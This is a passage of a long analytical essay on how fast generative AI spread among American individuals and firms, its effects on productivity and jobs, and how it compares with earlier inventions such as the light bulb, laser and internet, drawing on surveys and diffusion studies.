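When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, most Americans already owned everything they needed to use it. The best record of generative AI's spread comes from a survey that three economists, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, have run every quarter since August 2024. About 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 answer each time. The economists count anyone who uses generative AI at work or elsewhere, however rarely, as an adopter.

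The first survey in the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) put adoption of generative AI at 39.4%. The paper compares this with the personal computer and the internet, counting from the first mass-market version of each technology. It dates the PC from August 1981, when IBM launched its model, and the internet from April 1995, when the American government opened it to commercial traffic. The PC had reached about 20% of people after three years, and the internet about 20% after two. The internet took roughly five years to reach the level generative AI reached in two, and the PC took about twelve.

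These starting dates favour the internet in one respect, because 14% of American adults were already online in 1995. But many people who wanted the internet in 1997 first had to buy a computer. Generative AI's lead is smaller at work than overall. An early version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* described workplace adoption as only as fast as the PC's, but the version published in 2026 changed this to "faster".

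The respondents in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) belong to an online panel and receive a small payment for each survey, so they might be keener on technology than most people. However, the paper reports that its figure for ChatGPT use closely matches one from a survey that recruited people by home address and included some without internet access.

Bick, Blandin and Deming have since revised their figure for August 2024 to 44.6%, and they put adoption at 61.8% by spring 2026 in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. A logistic curve through those two points has a growth rate, r, of about 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the refrigerator in the 1930s and 0.15 for household electricity. The internet grew almost as fast in the late 1990s but had slowed by the time it reached these levels. Judging by Pew's figures, the internet took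 nearly four years to go from 45% to 62% of American adults, while generative AI took 21 months. The true difference is probably smaller, because Pew, unlike the economists, counted people over 64, who were slow to go online. Extending AI's curve gives 90% adoption around 2030, but the same method would have predicted 90% adoption of the internet 13 years too early.

### Counting businesses and workers

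Business surveys give much lower figures. Between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) cites Goldman Sachs figures, based on the same survey, showing that the share had reached 25% by December 2026.

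*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) explains why three surveys from late 2025 gave AI adoption rates of 18%, 41% and 78%. The Census Bureau found that 18% of businesses used AI, while Bick, Blandin and Deming found that 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. The third survey asked executives and weighted each firm by its number of employees, so 78% is the share of workers whose firms use any AI, whether or not the workers use it themselves. Weighting by employees raises the figure because the largest firms use AI most, and the roughly 95% of American firms with fewer than 50 employees employ only about a quarter of the workforce.

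Weighting by employment explains only part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, weighted the bureau's own data this way and got 32%, still far below 78%. The remaining difference may come from how the questions are worded and who answers them. Executives may feel some pressure to report that their firms use AI.

The Census Bureau's estimates of AI use depend heavily on how it words the question. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about "any of its business functions". Under the old question, the share of businesses using AI rose by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025. The change of question then raised it by roughly twice as much. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*, which used the old question, estimated that the employment-weighted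 share had fallen to 11% and described demand as surprisingly flimsy. The fall may have been real, but 11% was about a third of the share that the broader question produced soon afterwards.

### Many users, few hours

Most workers who use AI don't use it every day. Gallup found in August 2026 that 53% of American employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily. *AI Use at Work Rises*, by Kemp, reports shares of 45%, 23% and 10% a year earlier. The share using AI daily therefore grew by about 60% in a year, while the share using it at all grew by 18%.

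The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in a given week in spring 2026, but that it assisted only 6.3% of all work hours. If those users worked average hours, AI assisted them for about six hours of a 40-hour week, on average.

| Measure | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI | Spring 2026 | 62% | Bick and colleagues |
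| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | August 2026 | 53% | Gallup |
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | Spring 2026 | 39% | The FRED Blog |
| Businesses that use AI | Late 2026 | 25% | IBTimes UK |
| Employees who use AI at work daily | August 2026 | 16% | Gallup |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | Spring 2026 | 6.3% | The FRED Blog |

All of these figures can be true at once. People usually quote the top of the table when they call AI's spread unprecedented and the bottom when they call it overhyped.

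To find out why use is so uneven, Bick and colleagues asked nearly 14,000 workers about individual tasks. They showed each worker the ten tasks listed as most important for their occupation in a government database, and asked which ones they did and which of those AI regularly helped with. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) summarises the results as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five used AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks had adoption above 50%, and none above 70%.

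Even among people doing similar work, some use AI for much of their job and others hardly use it. The task itself explained only about 11% of the variation in whether a worker used AI for it. Accounting for the individual worker raised this to 44%, while age, sex, race and education added very little.

One likely reason is that people have to learn how to use AI. Among workers who used AI for at least one task, those who had started at least six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks on average. Early starters may like technology more, so the researchers also looked at workers whose jobs included tasks for which other people often used AI. These workers were more likely to use AI for their other tasks and at home. This suggests that people take up AI for an obvious use and then find others, although people who like technology may also choose jobs with more tasks for which AI is often used.

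The nature of a job can also limit adoption. A common measure of what AI can do predicted that 61% of medical secretaries would use it, but only 16.8% did. For receptionists, the prediction was 54% and actual use was 7.6%. Bick and colleagues suggest that confidential records, compliance rules and fixed procedures may hold these workers back. Adoption was higher than predicted in jobs where people have more freedom over how they work, such as chief executives and special education teachers. Some of these gaps are probably noise. The figure of 60.7% for construction equipment operators may be based on very few people, because the comparison included occupations with as few as 20 respondents.

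People's use of AI can also grow quickly after they adopt it. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured the output of the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to large organisations, in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Total output rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among firms that had already adopted it by June 2025. A count of adopters would therefore miss about half of the growth. OpenAI's own staff and contractors carried out the study, and output is only a rough guide to the work done, because longer answers aren't necessarily more useful. But electric light followed the same pattern, since people used far more of it long after their homes got electricity.

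### The effect on productivity

Arvind Narayanan uses the difference between users and hours to argue that AI's spread is less impressive than it sounds. In slides based on his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he notes that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. He puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875%. The figures come from the first survey, and the calculation is short:

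gain in output per hour = share of hours assisted × gain per assisted hour

The St. Louis Fed assumed a gain of 25% per assisted hour, in line with several experiments. Multiplying this by the low and high estimates of 0.5% and 3.5% gives 0.125% and 0.875%. People sometimes describe the 25% as a time saving, but a worker who finishes a job in 25% less time produces a third more per hour.

Bloomberg Law's *US Workers See AI-Induced Productivity Growth, Fed Survey Shows* (2025) reports the same economists' newer estimate that workers are 33% more productive in each hour they use generative AI. The table updates Narayanan's example with this figure and the latest share of hours.

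| Version | Hours assisted | Gain per assisted hour | Gain in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan, low | 0.5% | 25% | 0.125% |
| Narayanan, high | 3.5% | 25% | 0.875% |
| Spring 2026, original gain | 6.3% | 25% | 1.6% |
| Spring 2026, newer gain | 6.3% | 33% | 2.1% |

Bick, Blandin and Deming also ask workers how much longer their week's work would have taken without AI. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, they estimate that AI saved 2.2% of all work hours in spring 2026, up from 1.4% in late 2024. This is close to the figure in the last row of the table but doesn't independently confirm it, because both rely on workers' answers to the same survey.

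If the reported savings are real and workers used the time to produce more, AI added about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth over those 18 months. That would be substantial, since American productivity grew by only about 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016. Narayanan's example was reasonable when he gave it, but even the top of his range is now too low by a factor of about two.

The estimate could still be too high, because workers may overestimate the time they save or spend it on something other than work. It could also be too low, because the formula gives every hour the same value, although computing and professional workers use AI most and tend to earn more. The formula also leaves out work that AI agents do unattended and any improvement in the quality of the work.

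Bick and colleagues estimate AI's effect on productivity by multiplying each task's share of all work by the share of workers who use AI for it and by their productivity gain, then adding up the results. If writing reports takes up 4% of all work, 40% of the people who do it use AI, and AI makes them 25% more productive, AI use in report writing would add 0.4% to total output. Doubling either the number of users or the gain per user would double this. AI's effect on productivity could therefore keep growing after adoption levels off, if better models increase the gain for existing users.

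Companies have been slower than their workers to report benefits. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive, but the share who said it had contributed to their company's operating profit had hardly changed in a year. The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* (February 2026) cites a large survey in which 80% of firms reported no effect on productivity or employment. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* finds that the benefits are mostly in individual tasks, with less effect on the wider systems of a workplace.

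Workers may be exaggerating how much time AI saves them, but companies could also miss a real gain. An executive could easily overlook a saving of 2%. A report that takes two hours less to write doesn't reach the customer any sooner if it then waits a week for approval. Even when a company produces more, competition may force it to cut its prices, so the benefit goes to customers. Profit is therefore a poor measure of AI's value to society.

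### What speeds it up and slows it down

Generative AI spread quickly among individuals mainly because they needed little to get started. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) points out that it runs on existing digital infrastructure and that people can use it by typing or speaking, without special training. On American farms, the car similarly needed less to get started than electricity did. Generative AI needed even less than the car, because its users had already paid for a phone and an internet connection.

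Falling prices help too. Many people can use a chatbot for free, and the cost of a given quality of answer has dropped steeply. But businesses seem to care more about what the models can do than about price. In data on companies that connect their own software to Anthropic's models, Appel and colleagues found that the most common tasks tended to cost more than the rare ones. Rapid improvement in the models may therefore have increased business use more than falling prices did.

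A company that buys AI may still have to gather the information the model needs, which can be scattered across old databases or known only to a few employees. Appel and colleagues think the cost of doing this may hold some firms back. Legal responsibility is another problem, because a hospital that lets AI help prescribe medicine still has to answer for mistakes, and its doctors and nurses must check the AI's work. Narayanan argues in his slides that a model can pass the bar exam and still be of limited use to a lawyer, whose job isn't answering exam questions and who can't risk invented facts.

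Management also affects how fast AI spreads. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found large differences in AI use between the United States and Europe and among European countries. Workers used AI more where firms actively encouraged it, and the gaps between countries were correlated with differences in how firms manage their staff. Differences in the workforce and in the kinds of firms also explained an important part of the gaps, and firms that encourage AI may differ in other ways, so encouragement alone might not close the gaps.

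Small companies can adopt AI easily without changing much else. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of 2,473 business owners who had completed a Goldman Sachs training programme. Although 86% used AI, only 15% had fully built it into their main operations. These owners are probably more ambitious than most, so the 86% doesn't apply to small businesses in general. But those who use AI without reorganising around it resemble early factory owners who installed an electric motor and kept the old shafts. Generative AI has therefore spread among individuals like an appliance that only needs plugging in, but many companies may have to reorganise as much as those factories did.

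### Whether daily life has changed

In September 2026, after several weeks off for his wedding, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert described AI as "still a rounding error in everyday life". In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) says he used it during those weeks only for searching and for creative work such as the wedding's seating chart. Family, food, transport and entertainment seemed to him almost untouched. He contrasts this with the industrial revolutions, which gave ordinary people cheaper clothes, preserved food, better light and indoor plumbing. He expects AI to take about fifty years to spread, and thinks that even then most Americans' homes and relationships will look much as they do now.

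Two months later, the technology scholar Lee Vinsel reached a related conclusion about adoption in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk published in his newsletter How to Think About Technology. He calls the pattern so far normal, "and boring even". Early adopters show other people what is possible, and those people try it and keep using it if it works for them. Hype encourages people to experiment, but in his view they soon trust their own experience more. He still thinks AI tools are clearly useful for historical research.

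The surveys support Vinsel's account of how people adopt AI, since workers seem to learn from one use and then try another. But they don't support calling the pace ordinary, because AI reached 62% of working-age adults in three and a half years, much faster than the PC or the internet did. People can learn about a new technology in the usual way but more quickly, especially when they can try it for free.

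Lambert's account of daily life is harder to test because it rests mainly on one person's holiday, though he works in AI and has no obvious reason to play down its effects. The account also fits the figures fairly well. Many adopters use AI only now and then, and a person can use a chatbot every week without changing how they eat, travel or spend time with their family. But his comparison with the industrial revolutions is uneven, because it compares less than four years of generative AI with goods that took decades to reach most homes. He allows for this, and says that AI will soon be as fundamental to office work as electricity, if it isn't already. Roughly half of the American economy is office work, so his "average person" is mostly someone who doesn't do that work or is on holiday.

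### Jobs

AI's effect on American jobs was visible by the end of 2026 but still small. Unemployment was 4% in November, when the number of jobs fell by 6,000. IBTimes UK reports that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Goldman also estimated that building data centres had raised construction employment by 319,000 jobs above the wider trend since 2022. One figure can't simply be subtracted from the other, because they cover different periods and count different things, and a laid-off designer can't easily become an electrician.

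Announced layoffs are a weak measure of AI's effect on jobs. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and layoff counts miss companies that quietly stop hiring. The monthly figures also vary widely. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 job cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November.

Goldman Sachs estimates that AI replaces workers in about 25,000 jobs a month and creates about 9,000 jobs by making workers more useful, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). The net loss of 16,000 a month comes to about 190,000 a year, or roughly 0.1% of American jobs. Challenger's count for 2026 averages about 13,000 announced cuts a month, around half of Goldman's 25,000. If both figures are roughly right, much of the loss comes from jobs that employers never filled.

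Several findings suggest that AI's effect on employment falls most heavily on young people. According to UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs*, Stanford researchers saw no mass displacement across the economy. But they found an employment gap among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and linked it mainly to reduced hiring. An average for the whole economy can hide a loss that falls on one small group.

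By contrast, a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that employers who used AI were more than three times as likely to have added staff as to have cut them, according to People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026). About 11% had cut staff in the past year, and only a fraction of those gave AI as a major reason. This doesn't show that AI creates jobs, because growing companies may be more likely both to hire and to buy AI. Consistent with the Stanford work, nearly half of the employers who reported cuts related to AI said that younger workers had suffered more than experienced ones, while 9% said the opposite.

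Workers who lose their jobs to AI seem to have a harder time than other laid-off workers. UA.News reports on a Goldman Sachs study of more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. The bank classified some of them as probably displaced by AI, based on their occupation, how much their industry used AI, and whether the employer had eliminated the position. It did not ask them directly whether AI had cost them their jobs. From 2025, these workers took about a month longer than others to find new work and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The same kinds of workers had fared no worse than others before 2023, which makes AI a plausible cause.

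Goldman Sachs considers these effects similar in scale to those of earlier waves of new technology. This supports the adjustment version of the comparison, but workers displaced in those earlier waves had slower wage growth and a higher risk of losing work again for years. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects net job losses from AI of less than 2 to 4% over the next five years. Even half of that would be several times Goldman's current estimate, so he would not take the small losses of 2026 as evidence that later losses must be small.

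### Effects that need few users

Once one person finds a mathematical proof, everyone can use it. In 2026 AI systems solved a series of famous open problems in mathematics. Lambert's example is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids such as air and water and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. An AI company can produce such a result with its own models and a few employees. The solution would have been just as important to mathematics if nobody else in the country had used AI, and it didn't raise the adoption rate.

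AI companies also use their models to write code and help with research on the next models. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, computer and information research scientists had one of the highest rates of AI use of any occupation, at 87.3%. They are too small a group to affect the national average much, and the survey doesn't measure how much faster AI makes their research. But any improvement they make can reach hundreds of millions of people quickly, because a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, while manufacturers had to install better electric motors one factory at a time.

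AI-assisted cyberattacks also rose in 2026. AI makes it easier for attackers to search many systems for weaknesses and to keep trying. A small group can harm thousands of organisations and their customers, including people who have never used a chatbot. Defenders use the same tools, and 85.4% of information security analysts reported using AI at work, so the damage will depend on more than the number of attackers with AI.

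Household adoption figures count the people who use a technology but leave out others it affects. Counts of household refrigerators had the same problem. The number of users may be an even worse guide to the size of AI's effect, because digital results cost almost nothing to copy.

So far, these effects have changed daily life very little. A proof about fluids doesn't shorten a flight or improve a weather forecast until somebody finds a practical use for it, and many proofs never have one. A drug discovered with AI would still need years of trials, and Lambert doubts that a patient cured by it would credit an AI company. Better models change ordinary work only when people use them for more of it, and generative AI still assists with only about one work hour in sixteen. Most people experience a cyberattack as a stolen password or a website that stops working, and both were familiar before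 2022. An attack that cut off a city's electricity or water for weeks would change daily life, and it could happen without any change in the adoption rate.

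## Whether earlier inventions solved a specific problem from the start

The day-one argument depends on a claim about history, that the light bulb, the car, the refrigerator and the internet each solved a specific problem as soon as they appeared. This is really four claims:

- People had the need before the invention appeared.
- The first version met that need.
- It did so better or more cheaply than its rivals.
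- That first use accounts for most of the invention's later effect on society.

With hindsight, anyone can find an earlier need for almost any invention, so the table counts a need only if people were already spending money or a lot of effort to meet it another way. The first versions are Edison's bulbs of the early 1880s, the cars on sale by 1900, household refrigerators before the Monitor Top, ARPANET in its first few years, and ChatGPT at its release. The scores are judgements, and some are close.

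| Technology | Need existed | First version met it | Beat its rivals | First use explains later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light bulb | Yes: people bought candles, gas and kerosene | Yes: it lit a room wherever there was current | Partly: cleaner than gas, but dearer | Yes: people still buy bulbs for light |
| Car | Yes: people paid for horses, trains and streetcars | Partly: it carried people, but often broke down or got stuck | No: a horse was better for most journeys | Partly: it is still transport, but suburbs needed cheap cars and good roads |
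| Refrigerator | Yes: households bought ice | Yes: it kept food cold | Partly: it needed no ice, but could cost more than a Model T | Partly: cold warehouses and rail cars also changed the food supply |
| Internet | Yes: researchers had to share scarce computers | Partly: it reached distant computers, but people mostly sent messages | Unclear: it could save buying a computer, but messages soon mattered more | No: email, the web and online shopping matter far more |
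| Generative AI | Yes: people paid for editing, translation and programming | Partly: it did all three, but made mistakes | Partly: faster and cheaper than a person, but less reliable | Too early to say |

All five technologies met an existing need, so meeting one doesn't distinguish AI from the other four. None of the four earlier inventions passes every test, though the light bulb comes closest, falling short only on price. But many people who list the light bulb really mean electricity, and lighting accounts for only part of electricity's effects.

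The comparison also depends on the starting dates. The refrigerator would score better if counted from the Monitor Top, and the internet would score much better if counted from 1995, because email was useful at once. But anyone who picks the most favourable date for the older inventions should do the same for AI, which would also have a clear first use if counted from today's coding tools.

### Uses that inventors did not foresee

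Other inventions also fit poorly with the claim that earlier technologies solved a specific problem from the start. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), the economist Nathan Rosenberg collected cases in which inventors and experts misjudged what a new technology was for. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent was titled "Improvements in Telegraphy", and the telegraph company Western Union declined to buy it for $100,000. Guglielmo Marconi expected shipping companies, newspapers and navies to use radio for private messages where running a wire was impossible. When public broadcasting was first proposed, a future leader of the industry could think of only one regular use for it, Sunday sermons.

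The computer did have a clear first use, solving equations for scientists. Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, denied that it had a large market. As late as 1956, the computer pioneer Howard Aiken said he would be amazed if a machine designed for differential equations also suited a department store's billing. Rosenberg partly defends Watson, since few businesses would have wanted a machine like ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, which contained 18,000 vacuum tubes and was more than 100 feet long. Watson was probably right about the computers of the time, but he did not foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable they would become.

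The laser is the closest precedent for what people now say about AI. It came out of basic research and was not an obvious substitute for anything. According to Hecht's *How the Laser Found Problems to Solve*, Irnee D'Haenens, a scientist at the Hughes laboratory, called the first ruby laser "a solution looking for a problem", partly in jest. In 1981, 21 years after the first laser, a New York Times article said that the laser was only then, "very slowly but surely", living up to its billing, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Today We Use Lasers For Almost Everything* (2017).

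Patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, at first refused to apply for a patent on the laser, because light waves had never mattered to communications. Their refusal was understandable, since a laser was of no particular use to a telephone company until optical fibre was good enough to carry its light over long distances. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once, and the first fibre-optic one, in 1988, carried 40,000.

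Thomas Edison predicted the phonograph's uses remarkably well but misjudged their order of importance. In *The Phonograph and its Future*, published in North American Review in 1878, he named dictation, mainly of business letters, as the machine's "main utility" and said he was designing the standard model for it. He also predicted recorded books for the blind, talking dolls, clocks that announce lunch, recordings of the last words of dying relatives, and music. His focus on dictation even affected what he regarded as a fault. The only loss he could hear in a recording was in the quality of the voice, which he dismissed as unimportant in practice, though it matters far more in a song than in a business letter.

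Offices already paid stenographers to take dictation, so the need was real. But early phonographs worked badly and had little effect on office work, according to the Early Office Museum's *Antique Dictating Machines*. By October 1892, *The Phonogram*, the phonograph companies' trade journal, was advertising recordings of bands, orchestras, banjos and singers, although the same issue had an article on dictation. The phonograph eventually succeeded mainly as a way to listen to music.

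Rosenberg admits that his evidence is anecdotal, though he says he chose many of the century's most important innovations. In a comment published with the paper, the economist Luc Soete suspected that the choice was biased, because historians may write most about the inventions whose effects surprised people. If so, these examples exaggerate how often inventors misjudge the uses of their work. Soete also thought some fields are much more predictable than others, and contrasted the steady miniaturisation of computer chips with the trial and error of drug research.

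The objection is sound, so Rosenberg's examples should not be treated as a rate. They still refute the claim that important inventions always have a clear purpose from the start. The popular list of light bulbs, cars, refrigerators and the internet has the opposite bias, because people who argue that earlier inventions solved a specific problem from the start chose ones whose purposes seem obvious. Even on that list, the internet did not have a clear purpose from the start.

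### Whether AI lacks a first use

Like the laser before it, AI has been called a solution looking for a problem. Axios described generative AI this way in 2024, and KMWorld's *What Problem Is AI Actually Trying to Solve?* complains that executives often say they are still looking for the best uses. The column also names several real uses, such as labelling billions of badly organised company files.

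In 2024 Jim Covello, head of global equity research at Goldman Sachs, asked, "What $1tn problem will AI solve?", according to Data Center Dynamics. He thought that replacing low-wage workers with very expensive technology reversed the usual pattern, and that the internet had been a low-cost solution even in its infancy. His objection is mostly about whether AI is cheaper than the alternatives, not whether anyone needs it. The internet is a doubtful example of a low-cost solution, because investors paid for part of it by covering the losses of Amazon and other online shops.

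By June 2026 Covello had changed his mind about consumers but not about companies. In *'At some point you've got to make money'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Covello called consumer adoption "magnificent" and far beyond what he had expected, but said companies were in many ways losing more money on AI than two years earlier. In his view, everything now depends on whether the businesses that use AI make or save money from it.

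Newport is more concerned with ordinary users, most of whom he thinks treat ChatGPT as a wordier Google and occasionally have it format an itinerary. He considers this useful, but probably less of an improvement to their lives than the iPod was in the early 2000s. He wants AI companies to make products that clearly help people before they talk about transforming the world. One reader replied that nobody had been asking for a thousand songs in their pocket before the iPod. Another had wanted exactly that, because a five-disc CD player wasn't enough. They disagree partly because a need can be defined broadly or narrowly, and plenty of people wanted portable music but fewer would have described an iPod.

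Miessler (2026) argues in *"Nobody Asked for A.I." Is a Stupid Argument* that people complain about problems rather than ask for inventions, and that nobody asked for penicillin, cars or electricity either. For AI, the complaints are about dull office work, bad customer service, loneliness and the lack of a doctor to ask. Miessler is right that the absence of requests proves little, but a complaint shows only that a need exists, not that AI meets it. People complained about illness for thousands of years while buying remedies that didn't work.

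The investor Paul Graham had given a similar reply in August 2023. *Paul Graham calls A.I. ‘the exact opposite of a solution ...’* (Mollman, 2023) quotes him as saying that AI solves "far more problems than its developers even knew existed". Graham had noticed that many founders in that year's group at Y Combinator, the start-up programme he co-founded, were experts using AI on long-known problems in their fields. He gave few details, and people who apply to a start-up programme are unlikely to think their problem is unsolvable. Y Combinator also profits if those companies do well.

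The strongest support for the sceptics comes from OpenAI. Greg Brockman, one of its founders, said its leaders had spent months listing possible products, perhaps medical or legal ones, before they gave up on choosing a problem first. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company had built its technology "without any idea of who our customers were going to be". The day-one argument is therefore correct about what OpenAI intended. Edison, by contrast, studied the gas business before he sold any bulbs.

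But users quickly brought their own problems to ChatGPT, which passed a million registered users within five days of its launch. *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used another AI model to label about 94,000 samples from early conversations. Help with writing made up 21.3% and help with programming 19.9%. Other people asked it to mark a résumé out of 100, or to plan a drive from London to Nice with stops to charge an electric car. The conversations came from people who chose to share them through a browser extension. These people are probably more technical than most, so the figure for programming may be too high.

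*RECIPE* (2023), a paper about teaching English writing, reports a survey of how students used ChatGPT. For translation, 28% of graduate students and 10% of undergraduates used it, and for help with code, 23% and 13% did. About half of each group used it for fun, which is consistent with some people trying it without a particular purpose. But 52% of undergraduates and 43% of graduate students used it for coursework.

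ChatGPT also did some of these jobs well enough to be useful. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) cites three experiments from 2023 that found gains from generative AI in customer support, professional writing and consulting. Generative AI therefore had several modest first uses, though none was as easy to name as lighting a room.

Those uses have already changed. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, found that writing fell from 36% of messages in July 2024 to 24% a year later, while searching for information rose from 14% to 24%. The number of writing messages still more than tripled, because total messages grew more than fivefold. The earliest users sent somewhat fewer messages during 2023 and then, from late 2024, more than ever. The study attributes the growth among existing users to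 better models and to people "slowly discovering new uses".

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that after six months, people had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first four weeks. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the count is cumulative and can't fall. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella provide better evidence from the complete chat histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In each country, the share of conversations in which people expressed their views or feelings grew from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more in about three years. Few people in 2022 would have named this as a chatbot's purpose. The participants did paid online tasks and don't represent their countries, but the trend also appeared within individual users.

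### What a first use can predict

Even if every earlier invention had solved a specific problem from the start, that would help explain their early sales more than their eventual effect. Edison could sell light to a bank because the bank already needed light, but nobody could have predicted from that sale what electric motors would do to factories. The steam engine began as a pump for flooded mines, and Rosenberg notes that people long regarded it as nothing else. Knowing how useful it was in mines would have been almost no help in predicting railways.

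A clear use doesn't guarantee even commercial success. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, had an obvious purpose and flew well, but it cost British and French taxpayers the equivalent of several billion dollars. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, in another comment on Rosenberg's paper, says 70% of new products that reach supermarket shelves are gone within a year. Presumably nearly all of them had a definite use, as a new soap does.

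These failures matter because a first use is informative only if it is more common among inventions that changed society than among those that didn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes this precise:

new odds of a large effect = old odds × (share of high-impact inventions without a clear first use ÷ share of low-impact inventions without one)

Suppose 20% of high-impact inventions and 30% of low-impact ones had no clear first use. Learning that a technology lacked one would multiply the odds of a large effect by two thirds, lowering a 50% chance to 40%. Nobody has measured the real shares, but if they are close to these, the day-one argument justifies only a small adjustment, even if we accept its premise.

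Each side therefore needs a further step to reach a conclusion about society. Sceptics have to show that a weak start will prevent the later uses from arriving. The most plausible obstacle is a lack of money, because early customers often pay for the improvements that make later uses possible, as lighting customers paid for power stations that factories later used. If AI's customers never pay enough to cover its costs, investors could stop funding it before the more valuable uses appear. Covello's doubts about company profits are therefore a better argument than the claim that nobody needs AI. So far, though, investment has continued. Covello predicted in 2024 that the largest technology companies would rein in their spending on AI if their shares kept doing worse than the market. The shares did lag, but the companies spent even more.

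People who think AI will matter more than the earlier inventions have to show that many uses add up to a large effect. Miessler claims that AI could work on millions of human problems and expects it to greatly improve them, but he doesn't show that it has done so for any item on his list. The laser has an enormous range of uses, from eye surgery to cutting cloth, but Rosenberg thought that none had a more profound effect than telecommunications, and that use depended on someone else's invention. The number of things a technology can do is therefore a poor measure of its effect. People who expect more from AI still need evidence that it can do whole jobs reliably, including the parts that people now have to check or finish, and that businesses and households will reorganise around it.

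## The range of speeds and effects in the historical record

A technology's first use is a poor guide to how fast it will spread or how much it will change society, so a forecaster needs measurements of both, preferably from many more than four technologies. The best-known study of speed, *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), examined 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, on average. Comin and Hobijn's 2008 working paper put the average at 47 years and gave the results for each technology.

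### How to date a technology's arrival

Few countries kept records of how many people or firms used the telegraph or the truck. Comin and Hobijn therefore used quantities that countries did record between 1820 and 2003, such as tonnage of steamships, number of cars and kilowatt-hours of electricity. A large, rich country has more of everything, so the quantity alone can't show when a technology arrived. They looked instead at how its growth slowed down. Leaving out a correction for income per person, their equation is roughly

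log of quantity in use = country's own level + log of the size of its economy + steady trend + a × log(years since arrival)

The last term rises quickly at first and then flattens. The log of the elapsed time goes up by 0.69 between the first and second years after arrival, but by only 0.02 between the fiftieth and fifty-first. If one country's curve is still bending sharply in 1950 while another's has settled into a steady trend, the technology must have reached the first country later. For each country, Comin and Hobijn found the arrival year that best matched the bend in the curve. The adoption lag is that year minus the year of invention.

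By this method, steam and motor ships arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, so the lags range from 25 to 171 years. The table gives the results in years for some of the other technologies. The study did not include the refrigerator.

| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag, all countries | Lag in the United States |
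|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 | 25 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 54 | 2 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 | 20 |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 | 15 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 8 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 15 | 10 |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 | 5 |

The average is a weak starting point for a forecast because the lags vary so much. Their standard deviation is 39 years, and the middle 80% run from 9 to 101 years. Differences between technologies account for 54% of the variation and differences between countries for 18%. Knowing which technology AI resembles would therefore help a forecaster more than knowing which country will adopt it, but people disagree about which technology it resembles.

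The lag also measures how long a technology takes to gain a foothold in a country, not how long a society takes to absorb it. On these estimates, electricity arrived in the United States in about 1902, when fewer than 8% of American homes had it, and cars arrived in 1900, when the country had 8,000 of them. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), which builds on the same model, separates the year a technology reaches a country from how intensively the country goes on to use it. The figure of 45 years is for a typical country, and many of the countries were poor, while the 15 American lags average about 21 years.

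The estimates are also rough. Nearly a third of the original 1,278 country-technology pairs gave an implausible adoption date, more than ten years before the technology was invented. Comin and Hobijn dropped these pairs, whose records were often too noisy or started too late to show the bend.

### Whether newer technologies arrive sooner

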